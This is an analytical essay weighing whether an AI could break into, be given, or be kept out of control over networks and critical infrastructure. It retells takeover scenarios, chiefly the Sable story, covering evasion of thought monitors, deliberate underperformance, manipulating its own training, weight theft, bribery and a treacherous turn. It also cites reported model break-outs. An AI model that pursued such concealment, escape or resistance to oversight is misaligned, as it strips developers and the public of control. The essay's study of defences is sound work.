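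The view also holds that an attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to close them all. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* says attackers search "a space they choose" and defenders must cover "a space they inherit". Someone attacking the imaginary water utility can pick the email server, the billing clerk or a supplier, whichever is weakest, but the utility has to protect all of them, including equipment its present staff never chose. Schneier writes in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that the balance has long favoured attackers and that AI could tip it completely. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) acknowledges that experts disagree about this, but also points out that many organisations run old software with too few security staff, and so can't use the best new defences.

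But the rule about one flaw describes only getting in, and an intruder usually has to do more. An intruder in the utility's office network still has to reach the pump controller, and a defender who notices any step may be able to stop the rest. So the rule supports the weak reading of the premise, that an AI could get into some systems, much better than it supports the strong one.

The case depends most on the assumption that a mind better than ours would find routes we can't list. In *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares begin with routes people can list. An AI could pay, blackmail or trick users, or simply ask them for help, as crime bosses have run their operations from prison. With internet access, it could do whatever a remote worker or a hacker can do from a computer. In *If the story started later, would the world be better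 prepared?*, they imagine that governments have secured both the internet and the laboratories that make DNA to order. They still expect a superintelligence to get through, perhaps by founding a cult or buying robots, but most likely through a channel nobody can anticipate. This claim is hard to test, because no list of closed routes, however long, could be evidence against it.

Finally, the AI has to hide until it is ready. Bostrom, in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his book, calls the moment when it stops hiding the "treacherous turn". He imagines researchers who test an AI in a sandbox and find that it behaves better as it gets smarter. They let it out, and once it is strong enough it turns on them without warning. The researchers could not have detected its bad goals by testing it, because a weak AI has the same reason to cooperate whether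 its goals are good or bad. Bostrom adds that an AI might even malfunction in some reassuring way and accept being switched off, if that led the engineers to trust its successor. In *Can we just pull the plug?*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly argue that the AI could have code running elsewhere before its operators noticed the escape.

Events in 2026 fit this assumption only in part. The models that broke out of tests that year, described in the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #78*, did so long before they were strong enough to resist their developers. But Anthropic discovered its own models' break-ins, the earliest of which happened in April, only when OpenAI's troubles prompted it to look.

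One version of the argument doesn't assume that the AI is smarter than people. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet, trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. He thinks we should worry about them, and so about an equally large number of AIs no cleverer than people. This version relies on the number of AIs instead of on routes that can't be listed, and the number is easier to check because that many AIs need a great many computers to run on.

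### The Sable story as an argument

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their case with a story about Sable, a new model from a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable remembers what it learns, reasons in lists of numbers instead of words, and gets more capable the more chips it runs on. Galvanic runs it for 16 hours on 200,000 specialised chips (GPUs) to see whether it can solve some famous mathematical problems. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable has no direct access to the internet, and Galvanic has safeguards that watch for thoughts about escaping. Overnight, Sable's reasoning drifts into a form that the safeguards can't recognise, so they don't raise an alarm.

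Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further the next day, strengthening whatever patterns of thought produced its answers. So while it works on the mathematics, it keeps repeating the thoughts it wants later versions to have. It proves a few modest theorems but leaves the greatest problem, the Riemann Hypothesis, unsolved, because a proof would attract attention. Sable gets out without hacking when Galvanic completes the training and releases it to corporate customers, who run copies on their own networks.

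Galvanic therefore provides the first step of the premise, a connection to the outside, by selling its product. Sable only makes sure that the product carries its plan. This stage depends on concealment and hardly at all on software flaws.

In the second step, copies of Sable begin to coordinate and steal the file of weights from Galvanic. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest several possible methods, including a corporate spy, a software vulnerability and data hidden in legitimate transfers, but don't say which one worked. The file is eight terabytes, so the theft would take almost 18 hours over the one-gigabit connection in the earlier example. Sable then gets hold of 2,000 GPUs, a hundredth of the number used in the original run, through some mix of stolen cryptocurrency, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity. One copy now runs where nobody monitors it. Sable later breaks into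 Galvanic again and replaces the weights of a smaller model, Sable-mini, which Galvanic then releases to the public.

Sable takes the third step, gaining power over physical things, mostly through people. It befriends lonely users, earns money as a freelancer with a video-generated face, and gets a human to set up robots in a remote barn. It tries to reach biological laboratories by bribing researchers and promoting laboratory software with AI built in. A virus it designed then escapes from an institute in San Francisco and causes cancers around the world. People devote every GPU they have to Sable-mini to design cures, and robots gradually replace the workers who die.

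Nobody tries the fourth step, stopping Sable, because nobody knows there is anything to stop. Three years after leaving Galvanic, Sable works out how to improve itself without changing its goals. It becomes a superintelligence, and humanity dies out.

The story contains less hacking than its reputation suggests. Sable breaks into other people's systems to get its weights and chips and to carry out some sabotage of rival companies, but people give it almost everything else. It never seizes a power grid or a missile. Even though the story was written to support the first view, air gaps keep Sable out of some military AI laboratories, and it responds by looking for ways to weaken human control in general.

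Yudkowsky and Soares say in *Why did you pick this setup?* that their story "arbitrarily follows one route among many" to the same end, and they don't offer its details as predictions. They picked a setting close to the present because it was easier to write, and they think ten or a hundred such stories would be more convincing. *Why is Galvanic depicted as being fairly careful?* explains that they made the company fairly careful so that readers wouldn't attribute Sable's success to the authors' cynicism about AI companies.

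This is a fair defence against a reader who finds a fault in one scene, but it also means the story can't serve as evidence. The case depends on the general arguments in the first part of the book, as Yudkowsky and Soares say themselves. The three alternative openings they sketch describe different ways for an AI to become very capable, such as a breakthrough in memory or slow progress over many years. None of them describes another way into a guarded system, so they don't help with the question of reach.

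Scott Alexander, who reviewed the book on his blog Astral Codex Ten, shares many of Yudkowsky and Soares's worries but put his own estimate of catastrophe below 25 per cent. He disliked the invented technique that makes Sable smarter when it runs on more chips. He thought it was there to make one AI turn suddenly from safe to dangerous, and that a story about many gradually improving AIs would have made fewer assumptions. He also found the hacking and the virus needlessly dramatic. He thought they were still answering critics from about 2005, who believed nobody would be foolish enough to connect such an AI to anything.

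A 2026 video retelling, made by the video channel AI in Context for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, removed some of these inventions. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the changes. In the video, Sable reasons in tokens, the pieces of text that current models work with. It runs as many separate copies instead of one enormous mind, and it retrains its own weights instead of slipping thoughts into Galvanic's training. The producers wanted to fit the story into 40 minutes and to show that a more capable version of existing technology might be dangerous enough.

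Their version answers Alexander's complaint about the invented technique, but it makes Sable's secrecy harder to explain. An AI that reasons in text leaves a record that its developers could read, and separate copies have to exchange messages to conspire. Unlike the book's stranger machine, this Sable would also need permission to change its own weights, or a way to get around that restriction, before it could retrain itself.

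### The arithmetic of many routes

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that when nearly all paths lead to the same end, one can predict the end without knowing the path. Simple probability shows when this works. Suppose, again only for illustration, that an AI has ten independent routes out of its developers' control, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. The chance that all ten fail is 0.9 to the power of ten, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one works is about 65 per cent, although each would probably fail. With thirty such routes it would be about 96 per cent.

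That calculation lets the AI try every route, however many of the earlier attempts failed. A failed attempt may instead give it away. Suppose that each attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success and a 20 per cent chance that somebody catches the AI and ends the matter. In the remaining 70 per cent of cases the attempt fails unnoticed, and the AI can try again. If *p* is its chance of ever succeeding, then

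*p* = 0.1 + 0.7*p*, so *p* = 0.1 / 0.3 = 1/3.

The AI succeeds about 33 per cent of the time with an unlimited supply of routes and 32 per cent of the time with only ten attempts, so the extra routes add almost nothing. A failure that nobody notices leaves the AI where it was, so the outcome depends on whether it succeeds before somebody catches it.

The AI's chance of eventually succeeding therefore depends heavily on how well it hides. If the chance of being caught on each attempt is 2 per cent instead of 20, the AI eventually succeeds 83 per cent of the time. If it is 50 per cent, the AI succeeds only 17 per cent of the time. The view therefore depends on an AI that hides well, and having many routes can't make up for hiding badly. It also matters what people do after they catch the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that companies have repeatedly seen models plan to steal their own weights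 and found reasons to dismiss each incident. If people stop the AI only half the times they catch it, and it otherwise carries on as before, its chance of success rises from a third to a half.

The 65 per cent figure also holds only if the routes succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that all ten pass through the same guarded connection out of the building, and that the guard fails 20 per cent of the time. When it fails, each route works half the time, so each still has a 10 per cent chance overall. But the chance that at least one works is now 0.2 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰), or just under 20 per cent. Adding routes cannot raise it above 20 per cent, because the guard blocks all of them the rest of the time. If the guard fails only 10 per cent of the time, but every route works when it does, the chance is 10 per cent however many routes there are.

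Dependence therefore made the four steps of the premise more likely to all hold, but it makes ten routes less likely to include one that works. Someone who holds the first view could reply that an AI would look for routes that don't share a guard, for instance by bribing an employee if it could not get past the firewall. That is reasonable, and it means the number of independent routes matters more than the total.

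### Talking the way out

The oldest dispute about how an AI could get into networks concerned an AI with no network connection. In the early 2000s, some people proposed keeping any dangerous AI in a "box", a sealed computer that could only exchange text with a human gatekeeper. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could talk the gatekeeper into releasing it. To show this, he played the AI in private online chats while someone else played the gatekeeper, an experiment The Spectator dates to 2002. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?* Yudkowsky recalls a bet in which only the gatekeeper risked money, $20. He talked his way out and the gatekeeper paid. He says he used no trick, such as offering the gatekeeper $21.

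These games influenced many people who later worked on AI safety, but they are weak evidence. Very few were played, and the players were volunteers with little to lose. The gatekeepers knew that letting Yudkowsky out would not release a real AI. He never published the transcripts, so nobody else can judge whether his arguments would work on a guard at a real laboratory. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that gatekeepers won some of the games. A superintelligence might be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky, but the games can't measure that. They do show that a person who expects to refuse may give in, which some of his opponents had doubted.

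The same post discusses a proposal from researchers at RAND to require several people to agree before anyone can bypass a safeguard. If an AI has a 30 per cent chance of persuading any one person, and three people decide independently, its chance of persuading all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent. This calculation also assumes independence, and three colleagues who hear the same argument and trust one another's judgement may all give in together.

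Yudkowsky and Soares now answer that AI companies won't keep their systems in a box. They also had a more general argument when people still debated the idea, and they repeat it on the book's website. In their example, an AI may speak to only one person, Alice, whose employers want it to produce miraculous technology. Alice will have to carry out many steps that she doesn't understand, so the AI can act through her even if it never persuades her to open the box. They say that an AI that can't affect the world is safe but useless, and that letting it be useful gives up the safety.

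This argument is stronger than the one from the role-playing games, because anyone can check the reasoning. It applies best where nobody can verify the AI's work, as with a new drug or machine. It applies less well to mathematical proofs, the sort of work Galvanic gave Sable, because a simple program can check a proof line by line and a proof gives people nothing to build.

### What "smarter" explains

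The main objection to the first view is that it relies on the word "smarter" wherever the story lacks an explanation. *The Futility of Intelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests two ways to test such claims. A reader can delete the words "use its superhuman intelligence to" and see whether the sentence loses any information, or replace "intelligence" with "magic" and see whether it explains any less.

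The Sable story does well on this test in some places and badly in others. Its account of how Sable influences its own training describes a mechanism, which an expert could examine and perhaps reject. But saying that Sable was clever enough to steal the weights by one of several methods explains about as much as saying it used magic. In a related criticism of Bostrom's book, quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis questioned whether a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom compares a superintelligence and a human to a human and a mouse, and Davis asked what would follow if they were more like an elephant and a mouse.

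Yudkowsky and Soares answer with an analogy to chess. Someone playing Stockfish, a program that easily beats the best human players, can't predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as it does. "That you will lose is, ultimately, an easy call," they write. Similarly, they argue, only a superintelligence could say exactly what moves a superintelligence would make. An article on the blog of Bostrom's publisher, Oxford University Press, says that film villains' plans come from human writers trying to satisfy an audience, whereas a real superintelligence's plans "would very likely work".

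The analogy works against the simplest form of the objection, because it is possible to know who will win without knowing how. Chess players predict results with the Elo system, which gives each player a rating. A gap of 800 points means that the weaker player can expect to score about one point in a hundred games. The stronger side also doesn't have to be good at everything. *Generalisation isn't actually that important*, another LessWrong essay, describes positions that Stockfish misjudges, although it still easily beats any human opponent. An AI's silly mistakes are therefore not enough to show that it would lose.

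But the Elo prediction rests on a record of past games, all played under the same rules. No such record exists for a superintelligence against humanity, so the confidence justified in chess doesn't automatically apply. Chess players also see the whole board and know every rule, while an intruder often has to find out what is on a network by trying things, and each try may alert the defender. Stockfish can also play again after a loss, but an AI in a laboratory may not get a second attempt.

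Greater skill also doesn't help equally in every contest. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw against any opponent, however intelligent. Some problems in computer security are more like noughts and crosses than chess. A good modern encryption key has at least 2¹²⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a trillion of them every second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. A clever attacker would instead look for a flaw in the software that uses the key, or trick its owner into revealing it. So the dispute is about whether the people and programs around the strong parts of a system leave an opening, and we can't settle that just by saying the AI is smarter.

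The starting position matters too. Chess players start with equal pieces, and even Stockfish can't checkmate a beginner if it has only a king. Sable starts with no money, no hands and no network connection, on computers that belong to its opponents. In the story, it becomes dangerous only after Galvanic has sold copies of it to companies around the world.

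## The case that people hand over the access themselves

Sable left Galvanic as a product customers had bought. People who hold the second view think this is the realistic part of such stories and the break-in is the least realistic. Organisations already connect AI systems to their mail, files and software to save time and money.

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang state the view most directly in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They write that "AI's power does not stem from any outright seizure", and that people lose control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. A company that refuses to rely on AI falls behind competitors that rely on it, and an army without AI would lose to one that has it.

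Four years earlier, Bruce Schneier had made a similar prediction in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), that "society will cede more—and more important—decisions" to AI systems as they improved. These systems were already making bail decisions, screening job applicants and helping to decide who got a bank loan. None of his scenarios needed a malicious machine like Skynet. In *The World as a Robot* (2023), Schneier wrote that "we've been building a world-sized robot without even realizing it." The internet has sensors, such as cameras and thermostats, and actuators, such as drones and driverless cars, and language models now improve the "thinking" part in between.

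These writers fear different things. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's distinction between passive and active loss of control. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions to AI because they trust it or because their competitors do the same. In the active kind, the AI circumvents or opposes human oversight. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe the passive kind in the lines above, although they also think one unleashed agent could be enough for a catastrophe. Schneier mainly expected AI to serve the powerful people who own it. The takeover stories require a mixture, in which people grant access for ordinary reasons and the AI later uses it in ways they did not intend. Granted access can replace the break-in, the second step of the premise, but it doesn't explain why an AI would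 misuse that access.

### How an agent gets its access

The billing clerk at the imaginary water utility spends every morning answering customers' emails. She signs up for an AI agent and clicks a button that lets it read her mailbox and the shared files. A programmer at a larger company might link an agent to the company's code in the same way. The employee makes this decision, often alone, and another click would undo it, provided somebody remembers that the link exists.

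Sometimes a supplier adds AI to a product before the customer has decided whether to use it. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* quotes a security company's co-founder on an incident at a hospitality firm, where human resources staff uploaded sensitive records through WhatsApp after WhatsApp had added an AI.

Next, the agent needs credentials. The mail system typically issues a token, a string of characters that works in place of the clerk's password until it expires or somebody cancels it. The agent can then do whatever the token allows in her name, and the mail server may record its actions as hers. A separate account with its own narrow permissions is safer, but a system administrator has to set it up. The administrator decides whether to give the agent access, or the clerk does if the administrator lets staff connect their own applications.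 Cancelling the token ends the access at once, but it doesn't retrieve anything the agent has already copied or sent.

Then the permissions widen. At first the agent only drafts replies for the clerk to send, and it has to ask her before it corrects the record of a disputed bill. If it asks 200 times a day and a proper check takes three minutes, she needs ten hours a day for checking. Her manager therefore lets it send routine replies and correct small errors without asking. Other customers complain about low water pressure, and the agent can't help them because the tank readings are on the control network. An engineer adds a firewall rule that lets the agent read them, though the firewall still blocks any connection that nobody has allowed.

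At this stage, the people with work waiting, here the manager and the engineer, decide whether to grant access. To reverse that decision, someone has to review the agent's permissions and remove those it can do without. Colleagues will notice the resulting delays but probably not any benefit.

Some jobs also need broad access from the start. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) describes an agent that has to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. The access it needs also lets it damage the saved results or use up the project's computing allowance. The paper calls this "ordinary engineering delegation, not a science-fiction scenario". Permissions that are harmless individually can also be risky in combination. In a hypothetical case that MeriTalk reports, a military AI has access to maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment records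 and deployment plans, all properly protected. When asked which units will struggle over the next 60 days, it produces an assessment of the force's weaknesses that no single document contained.

Finally, other work comes to depend on the agent. The utility's accounting program starts importing the agent's corrections automatically, the maintenance team plans repairs from its summaries of complaints, and the clerk moves to another job. This dependence results from separate decisions in separate departments, and nobody decides on it as a whole. To undo it, the utility would have to change its software and train a new clerk, which could take months. If an agent writes software, its code remains in use after its credentials are cancelled.

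So reversing course goes from taking a click to taking several months' work, while each person along the way sees only a small convenience. This is the mechanism behind the "apparently sensible decisions". But the utility's agent still can't run the pump unless the engineer lets it change the set point, perhaps so that it can fill the tank when electricity is cheap. That reason is plausible, but an engineer would probably recognise this as a more serious decision than letting an agent read a gauge. The view assumes that people won't reliably stop before taking that step.

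### How much access organisations have granted

The best recent figures for companies come from the consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which reports a survey of 1,719 people between 4 May and 8 June. Among respondents at organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said their organisation was scaling AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. The share at smaller organisations stayed at 22 per cent. About two in ten respondents overall, and 31 per cent at the larger organisations, reported scaling agents that write software. Nearly a third said their organisation had decided against buying at least one software product because it could build the same thing with such tools.

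These answers show how widely organisations use agents, but not what the agents are allowed to do. A respondent could be describing an agent that only searches a manual. The survey lists IT departments first among the places where agents are most common. This hints that some agents have broad access, because IT staff usually administer everyone else's accounts, but an agent in an IT department need not have the administrators' permissions.

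Military use has grown quickly too. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put their AI on its classified networks (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*). OpIndia's *Pentagon signs deals with 8 major tech companies to deploy AI* adds an eighth, Oracle. The Pentagon also said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used GenAI.mil, its main AI platform, in five months (The Straits Times, 2026, *Pentagon reaches agreements with 7 leading AI companies*). That platform handles unclassified work, so the figure doesn't measure how many people use AI on classified networks.

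OpIndia, relaying the same announcement, reports that users have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil. But an official told Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that they could not build agents on the platform or connect it to an inbox, and that they got far more done at home with a commercial product. The accounts may differ because the Pentagon counts simple assistants as agents, or because permissions vary between offices. Either way, the number of agents is a poor measure of what they can access.

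The US military appears to be moving toward giving AI more access. In October the Pentagon began a trial of AI to manage the classification and handling of sensitive information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The US Army wants agents that can attack enemy networks with "minimal human oversight", though it is not known whether a working tool exists (Help Net Security, 2026, *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*).

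People who fear rogue AI can also favour giving AI access to sensitive systems. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) warns that a rogue AI could threaten the United States as a hostile state does, and might be impossible to deter. Its three authors work at or with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. The paper also urges the government to bring the most capable models into national security work, noting that China already ties its AI companies closely to its army. Hendrycks and his co-authors likewise call the careful integration of AI into military command "increasingly essential". Neither paper is inconsistent, since people can think a step is dangerous and still think it more dangerous to let a rival take it alone. But if people who warn about rogue AI also recommend bringing AI into military work, warnings alone are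 unlikely to keep AI disconnected.

### From the sealed box to the connected product

When Yudkowsky played his games with gatekeepers, both sides assumed that the builders of a dangerous AI would at least try to keep it offline. Few companies now do this. In 2021 OpenAI trained a version of its model GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser, sending search queries and following links. In the internet forum discussion *AI box question*, one commenter doubted that boxing was still a live debate, because people were "lining up" to give AI systems full web access.

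The change affects every stage from training to sale. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AIs don't have internet access during training, but that developers train them on internet-connected computers, often rented from a cloud company. Developers also let models run programs, and they test agents by giving them tools and tasks, since testing a model without tools would reveal little about what an agent can do. By the time a company sells the model, its connections are a large part of the product, because an assistant is worth more if it can read someone's email, photos and calendar.

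Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to competition. They argue that if one company kept its AI tightly confined, a more reckless one would build the AI that mattered. They therefore accept much of the second view. Their old argument may also have helped cause the change, because developers who believed that no box could hold a superintelligence had less reason to confine weaker systems.

People already connect commercial models to the internet, so a story hardly needs to explain how such a model gets online. But an internet connection is still far from permission to control someone's equipment, such as a pump.

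### Bounded, logged and revocable

Defenders of these arrangements can point out that access granted by an employer is easier to control than access gained by breaking in. The agent can use only the accounts and tools it has been given, the software around the model can record each request, and the employer can look up the agent's permissions and cancel them. A company that discovers an intruder has to find out where he is and what he has taken. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, take the danger seriously but concede that delegation alone does not amount to a permanent loss of control, since people may keep the right to decide, a replacement for the AI, and institutions that can change the arrangement.

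The usual reply is that all three protections depend on narrow credentials and attentive people, and organisations often have neither. If the agent works through the clerk's account, it has the same limits she does, which were set for a person who can send perhaps a hundred emails a day. The log may not show which actions were the agent's, and it is useful only if someone reads it.

One alleged case involves all three. The Geek's *Claude Code мог передать данные доступа к системе Пентагона стороннему сайту*, a Russian account of a WIRED report, says that an employee of the contractor Accenture linked a Pentagon system to a personal account with Claude, Anthropic's AI. Several intelligence agencies use the system. The agent had access to the environment where staff write and deploy code, and may have sent credentials to an outside website. According to WIRED's sources, it ran for two months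 before anyone found it. Accenture rejects the allegations and says that an independent investigation found them baseless. If the account is true, the Pentagon could have ended the access at any time in those two months but didn't know about it.

The evidence about monitoring is firmer. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, questioned ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says three of them didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The office that helps teach staff the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. Ten officials are a small sample, some of the projects were at an early stage, and monitoring might still happen on the projects where officials didn't know.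 But these officials were building the systems, and the Pentagon's own guidelines encourage monitoring.

A person's approval is supposed to catch what other safeguards miss. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who come to rely on automated suggestions stop examining them, and that an organisation may keep a human in the chain merely to take the blame. Schneier describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot, by design, guided 26 people badly around a building before a simulated emergency. All 26 then followed it, and most did so even when it pointed them to a dark room with no clear exit. People in a staged emergency may assume that the researchers will keep them safe, so the result may not apply to a clerk at a desk. But it does suggest that people don't always check a machine even after seeing it fail.

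One remedy in *Intelligent AI Delegation* is "cognitive friction", which means deliberately making approval take more effort so that people think before they agree. Organisations adopt agents to avoid this effort. MeriTalk reports that an Army agent cut one cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. An officer who spent 40 hours checking its work would lose nearly half the saving. A second AI could do the checking, but then the same question arises about its judgement.

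The Pentagon has shown that revoking an AI's access is possible but can be slow. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after the company refused to let it use Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. By September, officials had moved about 90 per cent of the classified work to other companies' models, Vincent reports. This was an orderly replacement, and the Pentagon could presumably have cut Claude off faster if it had been willing to interrupt the work.

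The defenders can fairly answer that these are failures of practice. With existing technology, the utility could give its agent a separate account, make the credentials expire every week and practise working for a day without the agent. Whether organisations will do this depends on their incentives, and here the second view is stronger, because organisations see the savings every day and may never have an accident.

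### What this means for the stories

If this view is right, *Colossus* is a better model than *Terminator 3*. A story in which people hand over control doesn't need a break-in or a superintelligence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose some degree of control to AI far less capable than a superintelligence. It adds that losing control at a lower level doesn't necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. For example, the utility might no longer understand how its agent settles bills but still be able to switch it off.

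*Colossus* is misleading in other ways, though. In the film, a single, deliberately irreversible decision gives one machine control of the missiles. Real organisations grant access in thousands of small steps, most of them easy to reverse at first, to many different agents. An expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists' opinions, warns that people will lose track of "millions of autonomous AI agents" whose combined behaviour nobody intended. That could cause serious accidents, but it differs from the takeover in the films, where one machine pursues one plan.

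The gap is smaller where many agents run on the same model, since a fault in the model could appear in all of them at once. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that it had been a mistake to rely on a single model. He was worried about falling behind, not about a takeover, but using several models also makes a shared fault less likely. Even with a shared model, an AI that handles the mail of ten thousand companies runs as ten thousand agents, each with one company's credentials. For the strong reading of the premise to hold, the agents would have to coordinate without their owners noticing, as the copies of Sable do, or break into the systems that nobody had connected.

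## The case that real systems are too well separated and guarded

Even if people give AI agents a great deal of access, the agents would still need a way into the systems that nobody connected them to. People who defend networks for a living tend to think the takeover stories fail at this point. *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) makes their case. It is by MalwareTech, who stopped WannaCry, a program that spread by itself through millions of computers in 2017. He assumes that an attacker will get into most networks sooner or later. But even an attacker who breaks in through a flaw that nobody else knows about lands on "infrastructure you control". The attacker must then take many more steps to steal or damage anything important, and the defender can block or detect them.

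This view therefore accepts the weak reading of the premise, that an AI could get into some systems, and rejects the strong one.

### No single network to take over

Vishal Misra's remark that the internet has no central switch also applies to the equipment on it. Water utilities in neighboring towns, for example, may run different control software, in which case a flaw that opens one utility's system won't open the other's. The utilities also have different owners who issue their own credentials, so a password stolen from a pump operator at one won't work at the other. Some of the equipment may have no remote connection, so someone would have to drive out to it. An intruder who has learned to break into the first utility brings some skill to the second, but still has to find another way in.

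Breaking into many separate systems takes a lot of work, but an AI could divide that work among many copies of itself. If breaking into each of 10,000 utilities took a skilled intruder one working day, one person would need about 40 years to get into them all, while 10,000 copies would need a day, provided they had enough hardware to run on. The amount of work is therefore a smaller obstacle to an AI than to a gang of criminals.

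The risk of discovery is a bigger problem for the AI. Suppose each break-in has only a 1 per cent chance of being noticed. The chance that 100 break-ins all go unnoticed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, and for 1,000 it is about one in 23,000. One alarm doesn't expose the whole plan, since somebody has to connect it with the others, and there may be no time to do that if the break-ins all happen at once. But an AI that wants to prepare quietly in thousands of places has to be extremely careful in each one.

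Systems are also less varied than their many different owners would suggest. According to MalwareTech, the number of machines infected by a program called SQL Slammer in 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds, and the program reached almost every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. WannaCry spread through a flaw in a very common method of sharing files. Anil Dash (2026), a software developer and writer, describes tens of millions of developers who start a project by collecting code from the internet, assuming someone else has probably checked it. Two utilities with different control software may therefore share a flaw in a component that neither supplier wrote.

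Industrial equipment has the same weakness. When attackers disrupted American water systems in July 2026, the FBI observed disruptions only on controllers made by Rockwell Automation. Water Technology's *FBI issues water infrastructure cyber-attack warning* (2026) reports that food factories, chemical plants and oil and gas systems also commonly use these controllers. So the variety of systems matters more than how many there are.

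Still, SQL Slammer and WannaCry did the same simple thing on every machine they reached. Operating a pump requires knowledge of the particular site, such as which of several hundred values in the controller is the tank level. Two utilities with identical controllers may have configured them differently.

### From an office laptop to the pump

Suppose an intruder, human or AI, controls the billing clerk's laptop and uses it to send one request to change the tank's set point to zero, which would stop the pump. In a well-run utility, the request must pass several barriers, each of which checks something different.

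An identity check requires the sender to prove they are someone the control system recognises. The clerk has no account there, so to pass as the pump operator, the intruder needs the operator's password and perhaps also a code from the operator's phone. The password should work on other systems only if people have reused it there. In July 2025, CISA and the US Coast Guard described what they found at an American critical infrastructure organisation that had invited them to search its network for intruders. A few administrator accounts had the same password on many workstations, and the passwords were stored in readable files. Anyone who found one of those files could have moved between the machines.

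Permissions determine what a recognised account may do. A control system might accept a clerk's login so that she can check a tank's level, but it should refuse to let her change the set point. If an administrator has given her account full rights, an intruder who takes it over gets those rights too. Even then, the intruder can't use them if a firewall between the office and the controls blocks the request.

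The firewall between the office and control networks provides the segmentation. It checks where a request comes from and what kind of traffic it is, regardless of who sent it. Engineers who need to reach the controls from the office side should have to go through a bastion host, a closely guarded computer that serves as the only entrance. If segmentation fails, an intruder can send requests to the controller but may still need a password to change anything. At one organisation, CISA's team found that an ordinary office account on an ordinary workstation could connect to the control network. The organisation had several bastion hosts, but they lacked the extra security and monitoring that such computers need. The test showed that a path existed, but not that someone could have operated the equipment through it.

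Monitoring checks for abnormal activity, such as a billing laptop contacting a pump controller at three in the morning, but it usually blocks nothing by itself. An unnoticed intruder has more time to retry the other barriers. CISA's team found no sign of an intruder, but it couldn't look for everything it had planned to because the organisation kept too few logs. Operators can't always rely on their screens either, since attackers linked to Iran have manipulated the data on them, according to the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026).

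An alarm also has to lead to action quickly. MalwareTech cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes, and in the fastest case 27 seconds, to get from their first foothold to another machine or a more powerful account. Many organisations need days to review an incident and contain it. He therefore wants software to disconnect a machine and lock its user's account automatically when it detects an obvious attempt to steal credentials. A false alarm does little harm if the machine is a clerk's laptop, but automatic disconnection is harder to recommend for a pump, because a mistake could cut off the water. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, notes the same danger for power grids and transport, where too many false alarms can cause needless shutdowns.

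The last barrier is the controller's own safety limits, which apply to a command regardless of who sent it. An engineer can program the controller to reject any set point below a certain level, or fit a float switch that starts the pump when the water gets low. An intruder who has passed every other barrier can then lower the tank somewhat but not empty it. If the limits also fail, the intruder can stop or perhaps damage only that one pump, and the staff may be able to run it by hand.

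Limits in software are only as secure as the controller that holds them. The Virginia Department of Health's *Cybersecurity Awareness Month* passes on federal advice to keep controllers in "run mode", which prevents remote modification. This can protect the program that contains the limits, but it may not protect the set point, which operators must be able to change during normal running. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that intruders disabled alarms and shutdown functions in some of the July attacks. They could not have remotely disabled a float switch wired straight to the pump's motor.

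Several imperfect barriers can be strong together. If each barrier stops nine in ten of the attackers who reach it, four barriers let through one in 10,000. A million attackers would then produce about 100 successes, and two more barriers of the same quality would cut that to about one. Each new barrier therefore offsets a tenfold increase in attackers. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models what happens if AI greatly increases the number of independent attackers, and concludes that small improvements in layered defences may be enough to keep up.

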